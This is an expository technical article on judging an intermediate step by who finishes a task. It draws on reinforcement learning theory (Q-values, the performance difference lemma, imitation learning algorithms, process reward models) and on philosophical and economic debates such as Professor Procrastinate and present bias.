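# Evaluating an intermediate action relative to whoever finishes the task

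## Why a step's value depends on who continues

In reinforcement learning, which studies how agents learn to act from rewards, the value of an action taken partway through a task is the result expected after it. That result depends on who makes the remaining choices. A line halfway through a proof, or an edit that leaves a program still failing its tests, can be a good step if one agent continues the task and a poor one if another does. The same problem arises in decision theory when a person acting now cannot fully trust their own later choices.

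The *starter* is the agent or person who acts first and leaves the task unfinished. The *finisher* continues from where the starter stopped, and the *handoff* is the moment the finisher takes over.

*Leave It Better Than Found* (Gomez Andreu, Amir and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaning robot that has to push a table aside to reach the dust beneath it. The robot can do its own job and still leave the table across a narrow passage, blocking a second robot that has to cross the room and cannot move furniture. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) notes that people often play a move recommended by a chess program and then find that they cannot follow it up. A good next move may well exist, but the player needs the skill to find it.

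### A step worth 2p − 1

In *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Dieckow and Murena (2026) give a decision problem small enough to work out by hand. They use it to study advice that a user may refuse, but it also fits a handoff if the starter makes the first choice and the finisher makes the second. The starter can take a safe step, which gives a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and ends the task, or a risky step, which gives no immediate reward and leaves the finisher to choose between two actions with rewards of +1 and −1.

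Say the finisher picks the right action with probability p. The risky step is then worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1. The safe step is worth 0.5, so the risky step is better only when p is greater than 0.75.

| Finisher's chance p of choosing rightly | Worth of the risky step | Worth of the safe step | Better step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (an expert) | 1 | 0.5 | risky |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | risky |
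| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | equal |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | safe |
| 0.5 (someone guessing) | 0 | 0.5 | safe |

In the row for p = 0.6, the finisher does better than chance and on average gains something from the risky step, but a starter who takes that step still leaves the pair 0.3 worse off.

The starter often does not know who will finish the task. If the finisher is an expert with probability q and otherwise guesses, the risky step is worth q, so the starter should take it only if an expert is more likely than not. Longer tasks require a more reliable finisher. Suppose the finisher has to make several choices in a row, each right with probability p independently, and any mistake brings the −1. If p is 0.9, the risky step is justified for two choices (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, above the 0.75 needed) but not for three (0.73).

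### The same example in symbols

A *state* is the situation at some point in the task, including everything that affects what can happen next. An *action* is one of the choices available in a state. A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Each action may bring a reward r, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards from some point onward, often with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The three states that matter in the example are s₀, where the starter chooses; s₁, where the safe step ends; and s₂, where the finisher has to choose. The example needs no discounting, so γ is 1.

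The *continuation value* of a state is the expected return when a named finisher, with policy F, makes every choice from there on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definitions, which in the notation used here are:

V^F(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting in s, with F choosing every action

Q^F(s, a) = the same expectation, but with the first action set to a and F choosing every action after it

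Q is the natural measure for a handoff, where the starter supplies the action a and the finisher supplies the rest. Textbooks are usually written with one agent in mind for both parts, but the definition doesn't require this. In the example, Q^F(s₀, safe) = 0.5 and Q^F(s₀, risky) = V^F(s₂) = 2p − 1.

The *optimal value*, V* or Q*, is the expected return if every later choice is the best available. Here V*(s₂) = 1 whoever the finisher is, so Q*(s₀, risky) = 1 and the risky step always ranks higher. No finisher can do better than the optimal value, and most do worse. At s₂ the shortfall is 1 − (2p − 1), or 2(1 − p). At s₁ it is zero, because the finisher can't make a mistake there. A starter who ranks steps by Q* in effect assumes that every shortfall is zero. Murphy calls computing V^F *policy evaluation* and computing V* *policy optimization*, and learning algorithms exist for both.

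The *advantage* of a step is how much it raises or lowers the continuation value of the state in which the starter took it:

A^F(s, a) = Q^F(s, a) − V^F(s)

The baseline V^F(s) is what the finisher would have got by taking over one step earlier. Dieckow and Murena's inexperienced user would take the safe step at s₀ and would guess at s₂. For that user, V^F(s₀) is 0.5, so the risky step has an advantage of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. For an expert who would have taken the risky step anyway, V^F(s₀) is 1 and the step has an advantage of zero. The starter adds most for a finisher who always plays safe at s₀ but would choose correctly at s₂ if put there. For that finisher, the risky step has an advantage of +0.5.

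### Competence, information and adaptation

The number p combines three things about a finisher: how able it is, what it knows about the work so far, and whether it adjusts to the particular starter. All three can change at once in an ordinary handoff, but experiments can isolate them one at a time.

To isolate *competence*, an experimenter keeps the unfinished task identical and swaps only the finisher. Liu and Qian (2026), in *Reach or Solve?*, do this with two versions of a language model, one trained to imitate demonstrations and the other trained further by reinforcement learning. They copy the state a starter has reached, including the visible history and the number of actions remaining, and let each version continue from its own copy. They define continuation value as a property of the state and the finisher alone. The expected result of a pairing, with W as starter and R as finisher,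 is then

J(W, R) = the average of V^R(s) over the states s that W tends to reach

The agent that starts a task determines which intermediate states arise, but the value of those states depends on the agent that finishes. The success rate of one agent working alone combines both effects, so an agent with a low rate might be a poor finisher, or it might be a good finisher that rarely reaches a promising state.

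*Information* can raise p without any change in ability. If the guesser at s₂ gets a note naming the winning action, p rises from 0.5 to 1. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupt an AI agent that is repairing software, freeze the files, and hand them to a second agent. They keep the starter, stopping point, files and finisher the same and vary only the *handoff record*, meaning what the finisher learns about the earlier work. The finisher may get only the files, or also a full log, a free-form summary or a note with set fields. They point out that a strong finisher may succeed with no record, but only after reconstructing what the starter did. Missing information can therefore lead to extra effort instead of failure. If the finisher at s₂ could find the winning action through investigation, with the effort valued at 0.2, the risky step would be worth 0.8 and would still be the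 better one, but a one-line note would have saved that effort.

Whether the information given to a finisher counts as part of the state is partly a matter of definition. Liu and Qian include the visible history in the state, so a finisher with a full log and a finisher with none face different states. KC and Budathoki count only the files and treat the log as something added. Either definition works, but "the same state" includes more in Liu and Qian's experiment than in KC and Budathoki's.

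*Adaptation* is harder to specify. Gomez Andreu and colleagues exclude it by fixing the second robot's policy, which responds only to the arrangement of the room. This makes the starter's problem tractable. The second robot shares its value function over arrangements, and the first robot maximizes its own return plus a weight times the value of the arrangement it leaves. People's policies are not always fixed. Suppose a finisher cannot tell the two actions at s₂ apart but has learned, over many handoffs, that one particular starter always sets things up so that the left-hand action wins. After that starter p is 1, but after a stranger p is still 0.5, even though the position looks the same. The position's value now depends on the starter's identity as well as on the position itself and the finisher's skill. Liu and Qian partly prevent this by not telling the finisher which model came before,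 although a visible history could still reveal a starter's habits.

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) defines ad hoc teamwork as the problem of building agents that can cooperate on the fly with strangers, without joint training or a protocol agreed beforehand. Most of the difficulty is in predicting what the partner will do, and *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) cites a line of work on partners who change their own behavior in response. Studies of people working with AI mostly leave out this mutual adaptation. Of the 50 works reviewed in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), both sides adapted in only 7. Only the people adapted in 12, only the AI adapted in 8, and neither adapted in the other 23 because the encounter happened only once. A one-off encounter can measure how well a finisher copes with unfamiliar work, but not how well the same finisher would cope after a month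 with the same starter.

### Judging a step without naming a finisher

One objection to judging a step by who continues from it is that a valid line in a proof stays valid even when a weak student has to finish the proof. It seems odd to call a step bad when the only problem is the person who comes next. Two other standards for judging a step fit that intuition.

One way to judge a step is by whether it is correct. *ProcessBench* (2024) tests whether models can find mistakes in mathematical solutions. The model must identify the earliest step that contains an error, or report that every step is right. The test stops at the earliest error because graders can reasonably disagree about whether the steps after it are correct. For example, if a step gives x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra after it may follow every rule but still use the wrong number.

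The other is the best continuation available, which is the optimal value again. Hamade and colleagues use it when they measure how much a chess move lowers the chance of winning, as estimated by a strong chess program. Liu and Qian line up their handoffs using a related measure, the smallest number of valid actions that would complete the task, which they compute from the environment without reference to either model.

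These two standards agree on the risky step in the example, which contains no error and leads to the best result on offer. They can disagree about a mistake that someone could still repair. A perfect finisher would notice x = 2 and correct it, so the optimal value might hardly drop. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) resolves this disagreement in its instructions to human graders. A step counts as a major mistake if the information in it is incorrect, or if nobody could still reach the correct solution without undoing it. Without the condition about undoing, almost no step would meet the second criterion, because a perfect finisher could correct almost any mistake.

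A wrong step can also have a high continuation value if whoever finishes the task is good at repairing errors. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) criticize a common way of training a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution and not only the final answer. The method labels a step by having a model complete the solution several times from that point and checking the answers. The completing model sometimes reaches a right answer from a wrong step, or a wrong answer from a right one. *SCAN* (2025) likewise describes such labels as estimates of what the completing model can do from a step, not whether the step is correct.

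Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of labels on two tests. When picking the best of eight solutions, the scoring model trained on completion-based labels averaged 65.9% accuracy, against 64.9% for one trained on human judgments of correctness. On *ProcessBench*, the model trained on human labels did much better, with 56.5 against 40.1 on a score that combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. The one-point lead on the first test is weak evidence, especially since a majority vote among the eight answers got 66.2%. The *ProcessBench* gap is harder to dismiss, because the human-labeled training set was less than a third the size of the other.

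The right standard depends on the purpose. Continuation value is best for choosing an action when the finisher is known, because a starter who relies on correctness or optimal value will take the risky step even when the finisher can only guess. Correctness is usually better for grading a starter's work. The starter seldom picks the finisher, so a mark that fell whenever a weak colleague took over would be unfair and hard to compare with other starters' marks. Optimal value suits questions about skill, such as how far a player's moves fall short of the best ones.

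The choice of training signal depends on what the model is for. A model meant to catch errors needs error labels, while one meant to produce steps that help complete the task can learn from continuation values. Those values can come from a different model finishing the task. For example, *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a reward that credits a step for improving a separate reference policy's prospects compared with the previous step.

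Sometimes the goal is to grade the handoff itself. Hamade and colleagues count a strong player's chess move as interpretable only if a weaker player can follow it up effectively. A move that the weaker player can't follow up fails this test, even if a strong chess program rates it highly.

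## Reinforcement learning theory: values under the policy that takes over

A starter who ranks steps by continuation value has to assume who will finish the task, and that assumption can be wrong. Let G be the policy the starter assumes will finish, and F the policy that actually does. Reinforcement learning theory mostly concerns a single agent that finishes its own tasks, but the mismatch arises there too. A learning agent estimates values under its current policy and then uses those values to change the policy, so a different policy finishes the task.

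### Improving on an old policy

In one important case the mismatch does no harm. Suppose an agent has exact values for its old policy G. In every state it now takes the action with the highest Q^G, which is the best action if G makes all the later choices. Call this new policy F. The later choices will in fact come from F, but the *policy improvement theorem* guarantees that F does at least as well as G from every state:

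If Q^G(s, F(s)) ≥ V^G(s) in every state s, then V^F(s) ≥ V^G(s) in every state s.

The proof changes one choice at a time. Let F make the first choice and G all the others. By the condition, this is no worse than G alone. Now let F make the first two choices. The second is also at least as good as G's own choice would have been, with G still finishing, so the expected return can't have dropped. Each repetition gives F one more choice, until F is making all of them. With s′ for the next state, the chain is:

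V^G(s) ≤ Q^G(s, F(s)) = E[r₀ + γV^G(s′)] ≤ E[r₀ + γQ^G(s′, F(s′))] ≤ … ≤ V^F(s)

In the two-step example from earlier, the old policy plays safe at s₀ and guesses at s₂. In the first round of improvement, the agent learns to pick the winning action at s₂ but still plays safe at s₀, because the risky step is worth only 0 if the old policy finishes the task. The agent then evaluates the new policy, under which the risky step is worth 1, and switches to that step in the second round. Repeating evaluation and improvement in this way is called *policy iteration*, and with finitely many states and actions it ends at an optimal policy.

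*Rollout algorithms* apply one round of improvement each time they choose an action. For each available action, the program simulates many completions under a fixed rollout policy, averages the results and takes the action with the best average. The rollout policy can be crude, since the theorem only requires the program to choose well relative to it. A better policy usually leads to better choices but takes longer to run, which leaves time for fewer simulations. Monte Carlo tree search, which took computer Go from weak amateur play in 2005 to grandmaster level in 2015, refines the method by using the results so far to choose simulated moves near the current position and using the rollout policy only for later moves.

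The theorem assumes exact values. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) starts from a known bound for approximate values. If the estimate of V^G is off by at most ε in any state, a policy that is greedy with respect to the estimate can be worse than G by as much as 2γε/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, that is 18ε, and with 0.99 it is 198ε. The theorem also gives no guarantee if someone worse than G takes over the task.

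### The performance difference lemma

To find out how much F gains or loses relative to G, one can use a result that Kakade and Langford proved in the same paper, the *performance difference lemma*. The version for tasks with a fixed number of steps T is easier to read, and Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give a short proof of it. Write J(F) for the expected return when F performs the whole task. Without discounting,

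J(F) − J(G) = E[ A^G(s₁, a₁) + A^G(s₂, a₂) + … + A^G(s_T, a_T) ], with F choosing every action

The subscripts count steps, and the sum covers every step. Each term A^G(s_t, a_t) is the advantage of F's action if G finishes from there. The expectation runs over the states that F reaches, which may be states G never reaches. Kakade and Langford's original, for tasks that go on indefinitely, uses an average over discounted visits, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), instead of the sum.

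The proof uses a series of handoffs in which F acts for the first t steps and G finishes. G acts alone when t = 0, and F acts alone when t = T. Moving the handoff one step later changes the expected return by the advantage of the extra step F takes, so summing these changes gives the total difference in expected return between F and G.

In the two-step example, G is the guesser, who plays safe, and F is the expert, who takes the risky step and then picks correctly. The expert's first step has an advantage of −0.5, as worked out earlier, and the second has an advantage of 1 − 0 = +1. These sum to +0.5, the difference between the expert's return of 1 and the guesser's 0.5. So a step can be a mistake by the guesser's standard and still belong to a better plan, if the expert also takes the next step. If the guesser takes over after the first step, the expected return is 0.5 lower than if the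 guesser had taken both steps.

The same argument, begun just after a starter's action a in state s, gives the error from assuming the wrong finisher:

Q^F(s, a) − Q^G(s, a) = E[ the sum of A^G over all later steps ], with F choosing those steps

If G is an optimal policy, no advantage can be positive, so the starter never underestimates the result. If F always chooses at least as well as G by G's values, no term is negative, and the policy improvement theorem follows. The size of the error matters less than how it varies between actions, because an equal overestimate for every action would leave their ranking unchanged. In the example, a starter who assumes an expert but gets a guesser overestimates only the risky step, by enough to reverse the ranking.

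The lemma computes the gain from switching to F by averaging over the states F visits, but an agent following G collects experience from the states G visits. Kakade and Langford call this problem a "measure mismatch". The guesser who plays safe never reaches s₂, so it never discovers the better choice there. Its policy has nothing to improve when judged from s₀ alone. In a larger example that Kakade and Langford analyze, each state in a chain offers two actions that lead away from the goal and one that leads toward it. With the chain's size parameter at 50, an agent choosing at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal.

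Their remedy assumes that the agent can restart from a wide spread of states, including ones its current policy rarely reaches. They also change the policy gradually, mixing a little of the new one into the old, which keeps the agent close to the states where it estimated the advantages. With a suitable mixing rate, this guarantees an improvement as long as the new policy's average advantage is positive, even if it makes poor choices in some states.

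### Q-learning and SARSA beside a cliff

A standard textbook example shows what happens when an agent values its steps as if it would make no mistakes later. The agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. Every ordinary move earns a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start. While learning, the agent picks a random direction 10% of the time and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. The code in *Numerical Computing with Python* uses these settings, with no discounting and a learning step size of 0.5.

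Two learning algorithms treat the next choice differently. After an action a in state s brings a reward r and leads to state s′, each moves its estimate of Q(s, a) toward a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), taking the best action a′ available in s′
- SARSA: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next

Q-learning estimates the optimal value Q*, whatever the agent does while exploring. SARSA estimates the value of continuing with the current policy, including its random moves, so its values "depend on the current exploration policy" (from the textbook chapter *On-Policy Learning*).

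Q-learning finds the shortest path, which runs along the edge of the cliff. SARSA finds a longer one through the upper part of the grid. During training SARSA gets the better returns, because the agent that follows Q-learning's path sometimes falls. The difference is easy to work out for two fixed routes:

| Route | Moves | Return with no random moves | Approximate return with 10% random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
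| Along the cliff edge | 13 | −13 | −50 |
| Along the top row | 17 | −17 | −22 |

A random move is equally likely to go in any of the four directions, so each move from a square beside the cliff has a 2.5% chance of ending in a fall. The edge route has eleven such moves, including the first, so about a quarter of attempts along it end in a fall. On the top route, only the start square touches the cliff.

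Q-learning and SARSA can both be right, but about different finishers. If the agent gradually stops making random moves, the edge path is best, and SARSA will come to prefer it too. If the random moves represent something permanent, such as an unreliable motor, Q-learning's values describe an agent that will never exist. The edge path is the better of these two routes only when random moves make up less than about 1.5% of all moves. SARSA's values also depend on who finishes. If a steadier agent took over halfway, they would be too low for the squares near the cliff.

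### Letting the expert finish

Imitation learning trains a learner from an expert's behavior. The simplest methods count how often the learner disagrees with the expert and treat all disagreements alike. Ross and Bagnell give the example of a car on a cliff road. Once the car has gone over the edge, an expert would just keep the wheel straight, which is easy to copy, so a learner can score well on agreement by driving off immediately.

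Their algorithm, AggreVaTe, scores each action by what happens when the expert takes over after it. It works with costs, so lower is better:

1. The learner performs the task up to a randomly chosen time.
2. It tries some action in the state it has reached.
3. The expert takes over and finishes, and the algorithm records the total cost from that action onward.
4. After many such runs, the algorithm trains a new policy to choose actions with low recorded costs, using the data from all earlier rounds as well.

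During training, the learner starts the task and the expert finishes it, but in use the learner has to finish too. Training it on the expert's completions can still work because of the performance difference lemma. With the expert as G and the learner as F, the learner's total shortfall is the sum of its losses at each step, measured with the expert finishing. If the learner loses little at every step in the states it reaches itself, it must do nearly as well as the expert overall.

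Ross and Bagnell use this to prove that, with enough data and enough rounds, the learner's expected cost is at most the expert's plus Tε, where ε is the average extra cost per step that remains even for the best policy the learner can represent. ε is small if the learner can choose nearly as well as the expert everywhere; otherwise, the bound allows a large loss.

They describe a case where this loss actually occurs. A driver can reach the goal by a short, narrow road with a cliff on each side or by a longer, safe road. The expert can drive the narrow road safely, but no policy available to the learner can. Some of the learner's policies can manage the safe road. If each action is judged by assuming the expert will finish the drive, turning onto the narrow road always looks better, so the learner takes it and eventually goes over the edge.

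This is the same problem as the risky step, and the earlier numbers show why the guarantee doesn't prevent it. Suppose the learner can only guess at s₂. Training with an expert finishing the task favors the risky step. The learner's guess at s₂ then loses 1 compared with the expert's choice, but the training data contain that loss whichever action the learner picks at s₀, so it doesn't count against the risky step. The trained learner gets 0 when it could have gotten 0.5. Its average loss per step is 0.5, so over two steps the guarantee allows its return to fall 1 short of the expert's, which is what happens.

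Ross and Bagnell also describe a method with the roles swapped, called NRPI. The states come from the expert's runs or another source of promising states, and the learner's current policy finishes the task, so the narrow road gets its true value for the learner. The weak point is now the choice of states, because the guarantee compares the learner with any other policy it could represent but means little unless that other policy would visit nearly the same states as the ones used in training. They recommend NRPI when no available policy is as good as the expert.

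### Mixing the expert's and the learner's completions

The expert can also be the weaker party. Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, ask whether a learner can still benefit from an expert, which they call a reference policy, when the reference is poor. They study structured prediction, where a program makes a series of linked decisions, such as labeling each word in a sentence with its part of speech. One policy makes the decisions up to some point (the roll-in), the program tries every available action there, and another policy completes the output (the roll-out). They compare the possible pairings:

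| Who reaches the state | Reference completes | Mixture completes | Learner completes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Learner | Not locally optimal | Good | Reinforcement learning |

"Inconsistent" means that the learner can appear to make no errors in training and still do far worse than the reference once deployed. This can happen whenever the reference reaches the states, because the learner never practices recovering from its own mistakes. "Not locally optimal" means that changing a single one of the learner's decisions could greatly improve its result. If the learner reaches the states and also finishes the task from them, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, which is much harder because the learner gets no help from the reference.

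The entry for reference-only completions is based on a small constructed example. At the first decision, action a leads to a loss of 1 if the reference completes the task, and action b leads to a loss slightly above 1, so the learner chooses a. But the learner's later decisions differ from the reference's, and b would have been far better if the learner had completed the task itself. It never discovers this because the reference always takes over. The reference's completions make b look too bad for a learner that has become better than the reference, whereas the expert completions in the narrow-road example make a step look too good for a weaker learner.

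Chang and colleagues' algorithm, LOLS, uses the learner's policy to reach each state, then randomly picks one policy to complete the rest of the task, the reference with probability β and otherwise the learner. An action's expected score is therefore βQ^ref + (1 − β)Q^learner. Someone starting the task would value the action the same way if the reference had probability β of taking over and the learner would take over otherwise. They bound a weighted sum of the learner's shortfall against the reference and its shortfall against versions of itself that change a single decision. If the bound is small, the learner either does about as well as the reference and is close to locally optimal, or does much better than the reference.

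In a dependency parsing experiment, the program had to find the grammatical parent of each word in newspaper sentences. The researchers used an optimal reference, a suboptimal one that chose well only in obvious cases, and a bad one that chose arbitrary legal actions. The percentage of words with the correct parent, when the learner reached the states, was:

| Reference | Reference completes | Mixture completes (β = 0.5) | Learner completes |
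|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

With the bad reference, the score was 13.6 points lower when the reference completed the task than when the mixture did. With an optimal reference, mixing barely affected parsing, but it lowered accuracy in a part-of-speech tagging experiment from 95.6% to 94.1%. In a third experiment, on classifying network intrusions, all three finishers gave almost the same result as long as the learner reached the states. These results support the warning about poor experts. They give less reason to worry about the narrow road, since completions by an optimal reference did at least as well as the alternatives in all three tasks, apart from a negligible difference in the third. Ross and Bagnell themselves call the narrow-road scenario pathological.

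A mixture doesn't remove that problem either. For the learner that can only guess at s₂, the risky step scores β × 1 + (1 − β) × 0 = β. This ties with the safe step at β = 0.5, and the learner takes the risk if the expert gets any more weight. Chang and colleagues identify a related limit in their guarantee. The action with the best average over two finishers may not be the best for either one, so some shortfall can remain even when the learner could represent any policy. They also prove that the number of updates needed to reach a locally optimal policy through single changes can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

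*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) adapts the algorithm to language models and drops the mixing probability, on the grounds that merging the two kinds of advantage causes theoretical problems. Instead, training starts with a version of AggreVaTe and switches after a set number of rounds to a reinforcement learning method based on the learner's own completions. Later methods for scoring a language model's reasoning steps also require choosing a policy to finish the task, called the prover policy.

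### What has to be known about the finisher

These results all require the finisher's policy to stay fixed during measurement. When the policy changes, the old values still describe the previous policy, so policy iteration measures again in every round. Most of the methods also need to return to the same kind of state repeatedly. Kakade and Langford acknowledge that the ability to restart from chosen states is a much stronger assumption than learning from a single irreversible run.

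Estimating these values can take many runs of the task. Ross and Bagnell note that a single estimate of an action's value may require a whole run, whereas simple imitation gets a usable example from every step. They suggest starting with imitation and using AggreVaTe only to refine the result. In Kakade and Langford's analysis, the number of runs grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

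Close decisions therefore need the most rollouts. Suppose a starter doesn't know p, the finisher's chance of choosing correctly at s₂, and estimates the value of the risky step by watching rollouts that each end in +1 or −1. The starter needs about 16 rollouts to separate that value from the safe 0.5 by two standard errors if p is 0.9, about 260 if p is 0.8, and about 7,300 if p is 0.76. A program can finish the same position thousands of times, but a person can't, and would learn from the repetition if they tried. A model trained to imitate the person could supply the rollouts instead, but the model would then be G and the person F. By the performance difference lemma, the starter's error would be the sum of the person's advantages, measured by the model's values, over all the steps the person takes.

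## Decision theory: predicting one's own later choices and others' overrides

People often leave work for their later selves, so the person who accepts a task on Monday (the starter) may also be the one who completes it on Friday (the finisher). Moral philosophers disagree about whether the starter should plan around what the finisher will do or the best the finisher could do. Economists study a similar problem in people whose preferences change over time. AI researchers study it in agents that can rewrite themselves and in agents that a supervisor can overrule.

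### Professor Procrastinate

The best-known example is from Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). A professor is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off, even though nothing would prevent him from writing it. The review would then come very late or never, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, someone else will write a somewhat weaker review.

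*Actualists* judge an act by what would in fact happen if the agent performed it, including what the agent would do next, so they think the professor should decline. *Possibilists* ask whether the act belongs to the best series of acts the agent can perform over the rest of their life, and they think he should accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) points out that the two sides can agree about what he is able to do. They disagree about whether a review he could write but won't should count among his options now.

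This is the two-step example again, with accepting as the risky step and declining as the safe one, worth 0.5. An actualist ranks the steps by Q^F, where F is the professor's own later policy, so accepting is worth −1. A possibilist ranks them by Q*, so accepting is worth 1. Most of the debate assumes that there is a definite fact about what the professor would do. If there is only a chance that he would write, and he goes by expected results, he should accept only if that chance is above the earlier threshold of 0.75. *Probabilism* offers an alternative to both views for people who think that free choices require an open future.

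### The case for planning around one's own failings

Actualism looks most convincing when the stakes are high. In Holly Smith's earlier version of the case, from 1978, a student needs comments on a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and doesn't deliver, the student gets no job offer. Possibilism still requires the professor to agree, however terrible the result of his delay, because he could write the comments.

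A friend who knew the professor well would surely advise him to decline. People also plan around their own failings when only their own interests are at stake. The philosopher Christopher Woodard describes someone who would benefit from a trip but is afraid of flying and would not board the plane. It is hard to believe this person should buy the ticket.

Possibilists reply that the professor has an unconditional duty to accept and write, and a conditional duty to decline if he won't write. On advice, Fred Feldman answers that giving it is the friend's own act, which the friend should judge by its effects. If a child always does the opposite of what you say, and lives depend on the child turning right, you should say "left", although the child ought to turn right. This explains the friend's advice without giving up possibilism. But the professor can make the same prediction as the friend,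 and he is left with one duty to accept and another to decline. If he acts on the conditional duty, he does what an actualist would recommend, and the two sides disagree only about whether he has done something wrong.

### The case against excusing them

Possibilists object that actualism lets people escape duties by being unreliable. Under actualism, the professor escapes the duty to write the review simply because he is the sort of person who wouldn't write it. This is harder to accept in an extreme case. If a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, actualism implies that he ought to kill one today, even though he could easily kill nobody on either day.

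Possibilism also keeps an attractive rule of logic, that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. Jackson and Pargetter give up this rule. They hold that the professor ought to accept and write, based on a comparison of whole courses of action, and also that he ought to decline, based on a comparison of accepting with declining. He can't do both, but he can avoid breaking either duty by accepting and writing. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their explanation that he ought to decline only because he would not write, so that duty would no longer exist if he did accept and write.

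This lets an actualist blame the professor for not writing and the murderer for killing anyone. It also makes duties depend on how someone divides up the options. Suppose a person's best option is going to work, the next best is gambling at home, and the worst is killing someone at home. If this person didn't gamble, they would kill. If the options are divided into only "gamble" and "don't gamble", the person ought to gamble, even though going to work is available and better.

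*Actualism, Evaluation and Prerogatives* (2019) discusses Pete Graham's objection to actualism. Suppose an agent can save two of three people without harm to herself, but will then choose to save the third and lose a leg doing it. Morality doesn't require anyone to give up a leg. If saving the two amounts to saving all three and losing the leg, then the agent may let all three die, which is absurd. An actualist could answer that the permission to keep the leg applies to the later choice, when the agent can still refuse. However, that answer relies on what the agent could do later, which is what possibilists say matters.

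Possibilism can also excuse bad character. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson describe a man who will give money to charity tomorrow only if he reads some moral philosophy tonight. He could play video games tonight and still give the money, which would be just as good. Possibilism therefore permits him to play, even though he will keep the money if he does.

### Counting only what one can secure now

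A third group of views, called *securitism*, counts a later act only if the agent can make sure of it now. Smith proposed an early version in 1978, and Douglas Portmore developed another in 2011. The test is whether some intention the agent could form today would lead to the later act. This separates two versions of the professor that the other views treat alike:

| If the professor decided now to accept and write | Simple actualism | Possibilism | Securitism |
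|---|---|---|---|
| he would still put it off | decline | accept | decline |
| he would write, but in fact he would accept with no intention of writing | decline | accept | accept |

In the first row, the professor can't now control what his later self will do, so he should treat that self's choices much as he would treat a colleague's. In the second, his later failure is part of what he is deciding today, so he can't use it as a reason for declining. Portmore adds that an act doesn't count as secured if the agent would need unreasonable attitudes to secure it. For example, a healthy dinner isn't secured if someone could avoid pizza tonight only by believing, irrationally, that their life depended on it.

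Portmore's securitism only partly answers the charge of excusing vice, because it still implies that the murderer ought to kill one person now if no intention he could form today would stop him tomorrow. Jacob Ross raises a different problem, using the case of a woman of good character who will be corrupted through no fault of her own. The best plan she can secure today involves killing one person in five years, but when the time comes she will be able to kill nobody. Securitism therefore recommends the killing in advance but forbids it once the five years have passed. Ross instead requires people to do, at every future moment, the best they can secure at that moment.

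*Moral Obligations* (Timmerman and Cohen, 2016) uses two senses of "ought". One sets out a person's duty. The other, which Timmerman calls practical, takes the person's shortcomings into account and may recommend a wrong act now to prevent a worse one later. This resembles the difference between grading a step and choosing it, since blame can depend on what the agent could have done, while planning depends on what will happen. Philosophers have not settled the debate between actualism and possibilism. *Actualism and Joint Harm* (Thieme, 2025) argues that the leading accounts of harm assume actualism and would do better with possibilism.

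The dispute matters less when the finisher is someone else. Possibilists base their view on what the agent can control, and the person who starts a task usually can't control a colleague who finishes it. A possibilist can therefore use Q* for their own later choices and Q^F for a colleague's.

### Changing preferences

Economists describe the professor's problem as a change in preferences. Suppose that today he would like to have the review written, but when the book arrives he will prefer to put it off. The numbers below show how much he values each outcome at the two times:

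```
Now          When the book arrives      Value now   Value then

decline ..............................     0.5          -

accept --+-- write the review ........     1            0
         |
         +-- put it off ..............    -1            0.2
```

*Naive, resolute or sophisticated* (Hey and Lotito, 2018) describes three well-known ways to deal with such a conflict. Naive people ignore it, resolute people refuse to let it affect their behavior, and sophisticated people take it into account.

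- A *naive* chooser ignores it. He compares 1 with 0.5, accepts, and then puts the review off, which by today's values is worth −1.
- A *sophisticated* chooser predicts it. He sees that he will prefer 0.2 to 0 later, so accepting is really worth −1, and he declines for 0.5.
- A *resolute* chooser accepts and then writes the review anyway, because that was the plan. By today's values he gets 1.

The economist Robert Strotz distinguished naive and sophisticated expectations in 1955, and the philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in 1990. In Peter Hammond's 1976 example, which has the same tree, a potential addict would like to try a drug and then stop, but after trying it would prefer to continue. The naive chooser wrongly assumes that the finisher will still have today's preferences. The sophisticated chooser uses Q^F with the later self, who prefers to continue, as the finisher.

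Preferences can reverse without any new information because people give extra weight to the present. *Sophisticated present bias* considers a choice between $100 next week and $110 in two weeks. The person multiplies the value of anything in the future by 0.95, and then by another 0.95 for each week of delay. Today the $100 is worth $90.25 and the $110 is worth $94.31, so the person plans to wait. A week later, the $100 is available immediately and worth $100, while the $110 is worth $99.28, so the person takes the $100 if allowed to switch. A sophisticated chooser predicts this switch by working backward from the last decision, and would pay up to about $4 today to make it impossible.

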